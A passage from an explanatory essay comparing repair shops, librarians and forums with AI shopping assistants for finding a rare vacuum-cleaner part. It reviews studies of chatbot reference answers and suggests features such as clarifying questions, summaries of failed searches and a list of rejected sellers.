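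Staff at a specialist repair shop can examine the broken paddle if its owner brings it in, which a librarian or forum member can't do from a distance. They can measure its shaft hole and compare it with spares from other machines. One member of the vacuum-cleaner thread recommended a shop because its owner knew the machines so well, even though the place looked like "an absolute junk pit". Such a shop may have no website for an assistant to search. Its staff can be wrong, and they have a reason to recommend what they sell, but the customer can often discover a bad fit at the counter.

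### Comparisons between librarians and chatbots

Studies since 2023 have compared chatbots with librarians on university reference and clinical questions, but none seems to cover product-finding queries. Their results also go out of date quickly. *How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?* (Lai, 2023) scored ChatGPT's answers to library questions of varying type and difficulty. The answers were fair overall but poor on accuracy. ChatGPT did best on questions about facilities and equipment and worst on problems with access to electronic resources.

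Lai also found that ChatGPT was weak at known-item searches that depended on a specific local environment. In a library, this could mean checking whether a book is available at a particular branch. That is probably the closest match to asking which shop has a BM-210 paddle, because general knowledge is little help with either. Current assistants can search the web and have far better models, so Lai's scores are a poor guide to how they would do today.

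The closest comparison for shopping is ShoppingComp, in which human experts recommended suitable products more precisely than AI models did. The experts worked from written requests, so the test did not measure how much interviewing the buyer or phoning a shop would have helped. A fairer test of human help would give a librarian, a forum and an assistant the same incomplete request, let each ask questions, and check whether the buyer could order the recommended product.

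### What an assistant could copy

For most purchases, an assistant's speed and price are hard to beat. It answers in seconds or minutes at any hour, while library staff work fixed hours and may be difficult to reach. Agosto and Anderton sometimes spent five minutes or more in a library's telephone menus before a recording told them to call back later. Human help is more worthwhile when the product is rare, a mistake would be expensive, or the assistant has already failed.

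An assistant could copy much of the reference interview. OpenAI's shopping research tool already asks clarifying questions, and any assistant could ask for the full model number before it searches for a part. It could also restate the request and ask about any details that look wrong, as the forum member did with the Hoover. Too many questions would annoy someone who just wants popular headphones, so the assistant should ask only when the answer would change which products fit.

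AI assistants can also phone shops, as Google's services already do for some users. A photograph and a ruler could partly replace a visit to a repair shop, but a photograph may not show whether a worn paddle will grip the shaft.

An assistant needs no new technology to admit failure. It could end a failed search with a written summary of what it tried, as RUSA's draft suggests for librarians. Making it do this reliably is harder. Most library staff in the telephone test did not name their sources, although their professional guidelines called for it. An AI model may follow a written instruction just as unevenly, so software should check for the summary before showing the user the answer.

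Remembering what the user has ruled out may be the most useful habit for AI assistants to copy. Having the old messages in a conversation is not enough, because they mix rejected shops with the assistant's own unsupported claims. The software could keep a separate list of rejected sellers and parts, with the reason and date for each. The reason matters because some rejections are temporary. A paddle for the BM-250 will never fit the BM-210, but a shop that was out of stock in March may have the right paddle in June.
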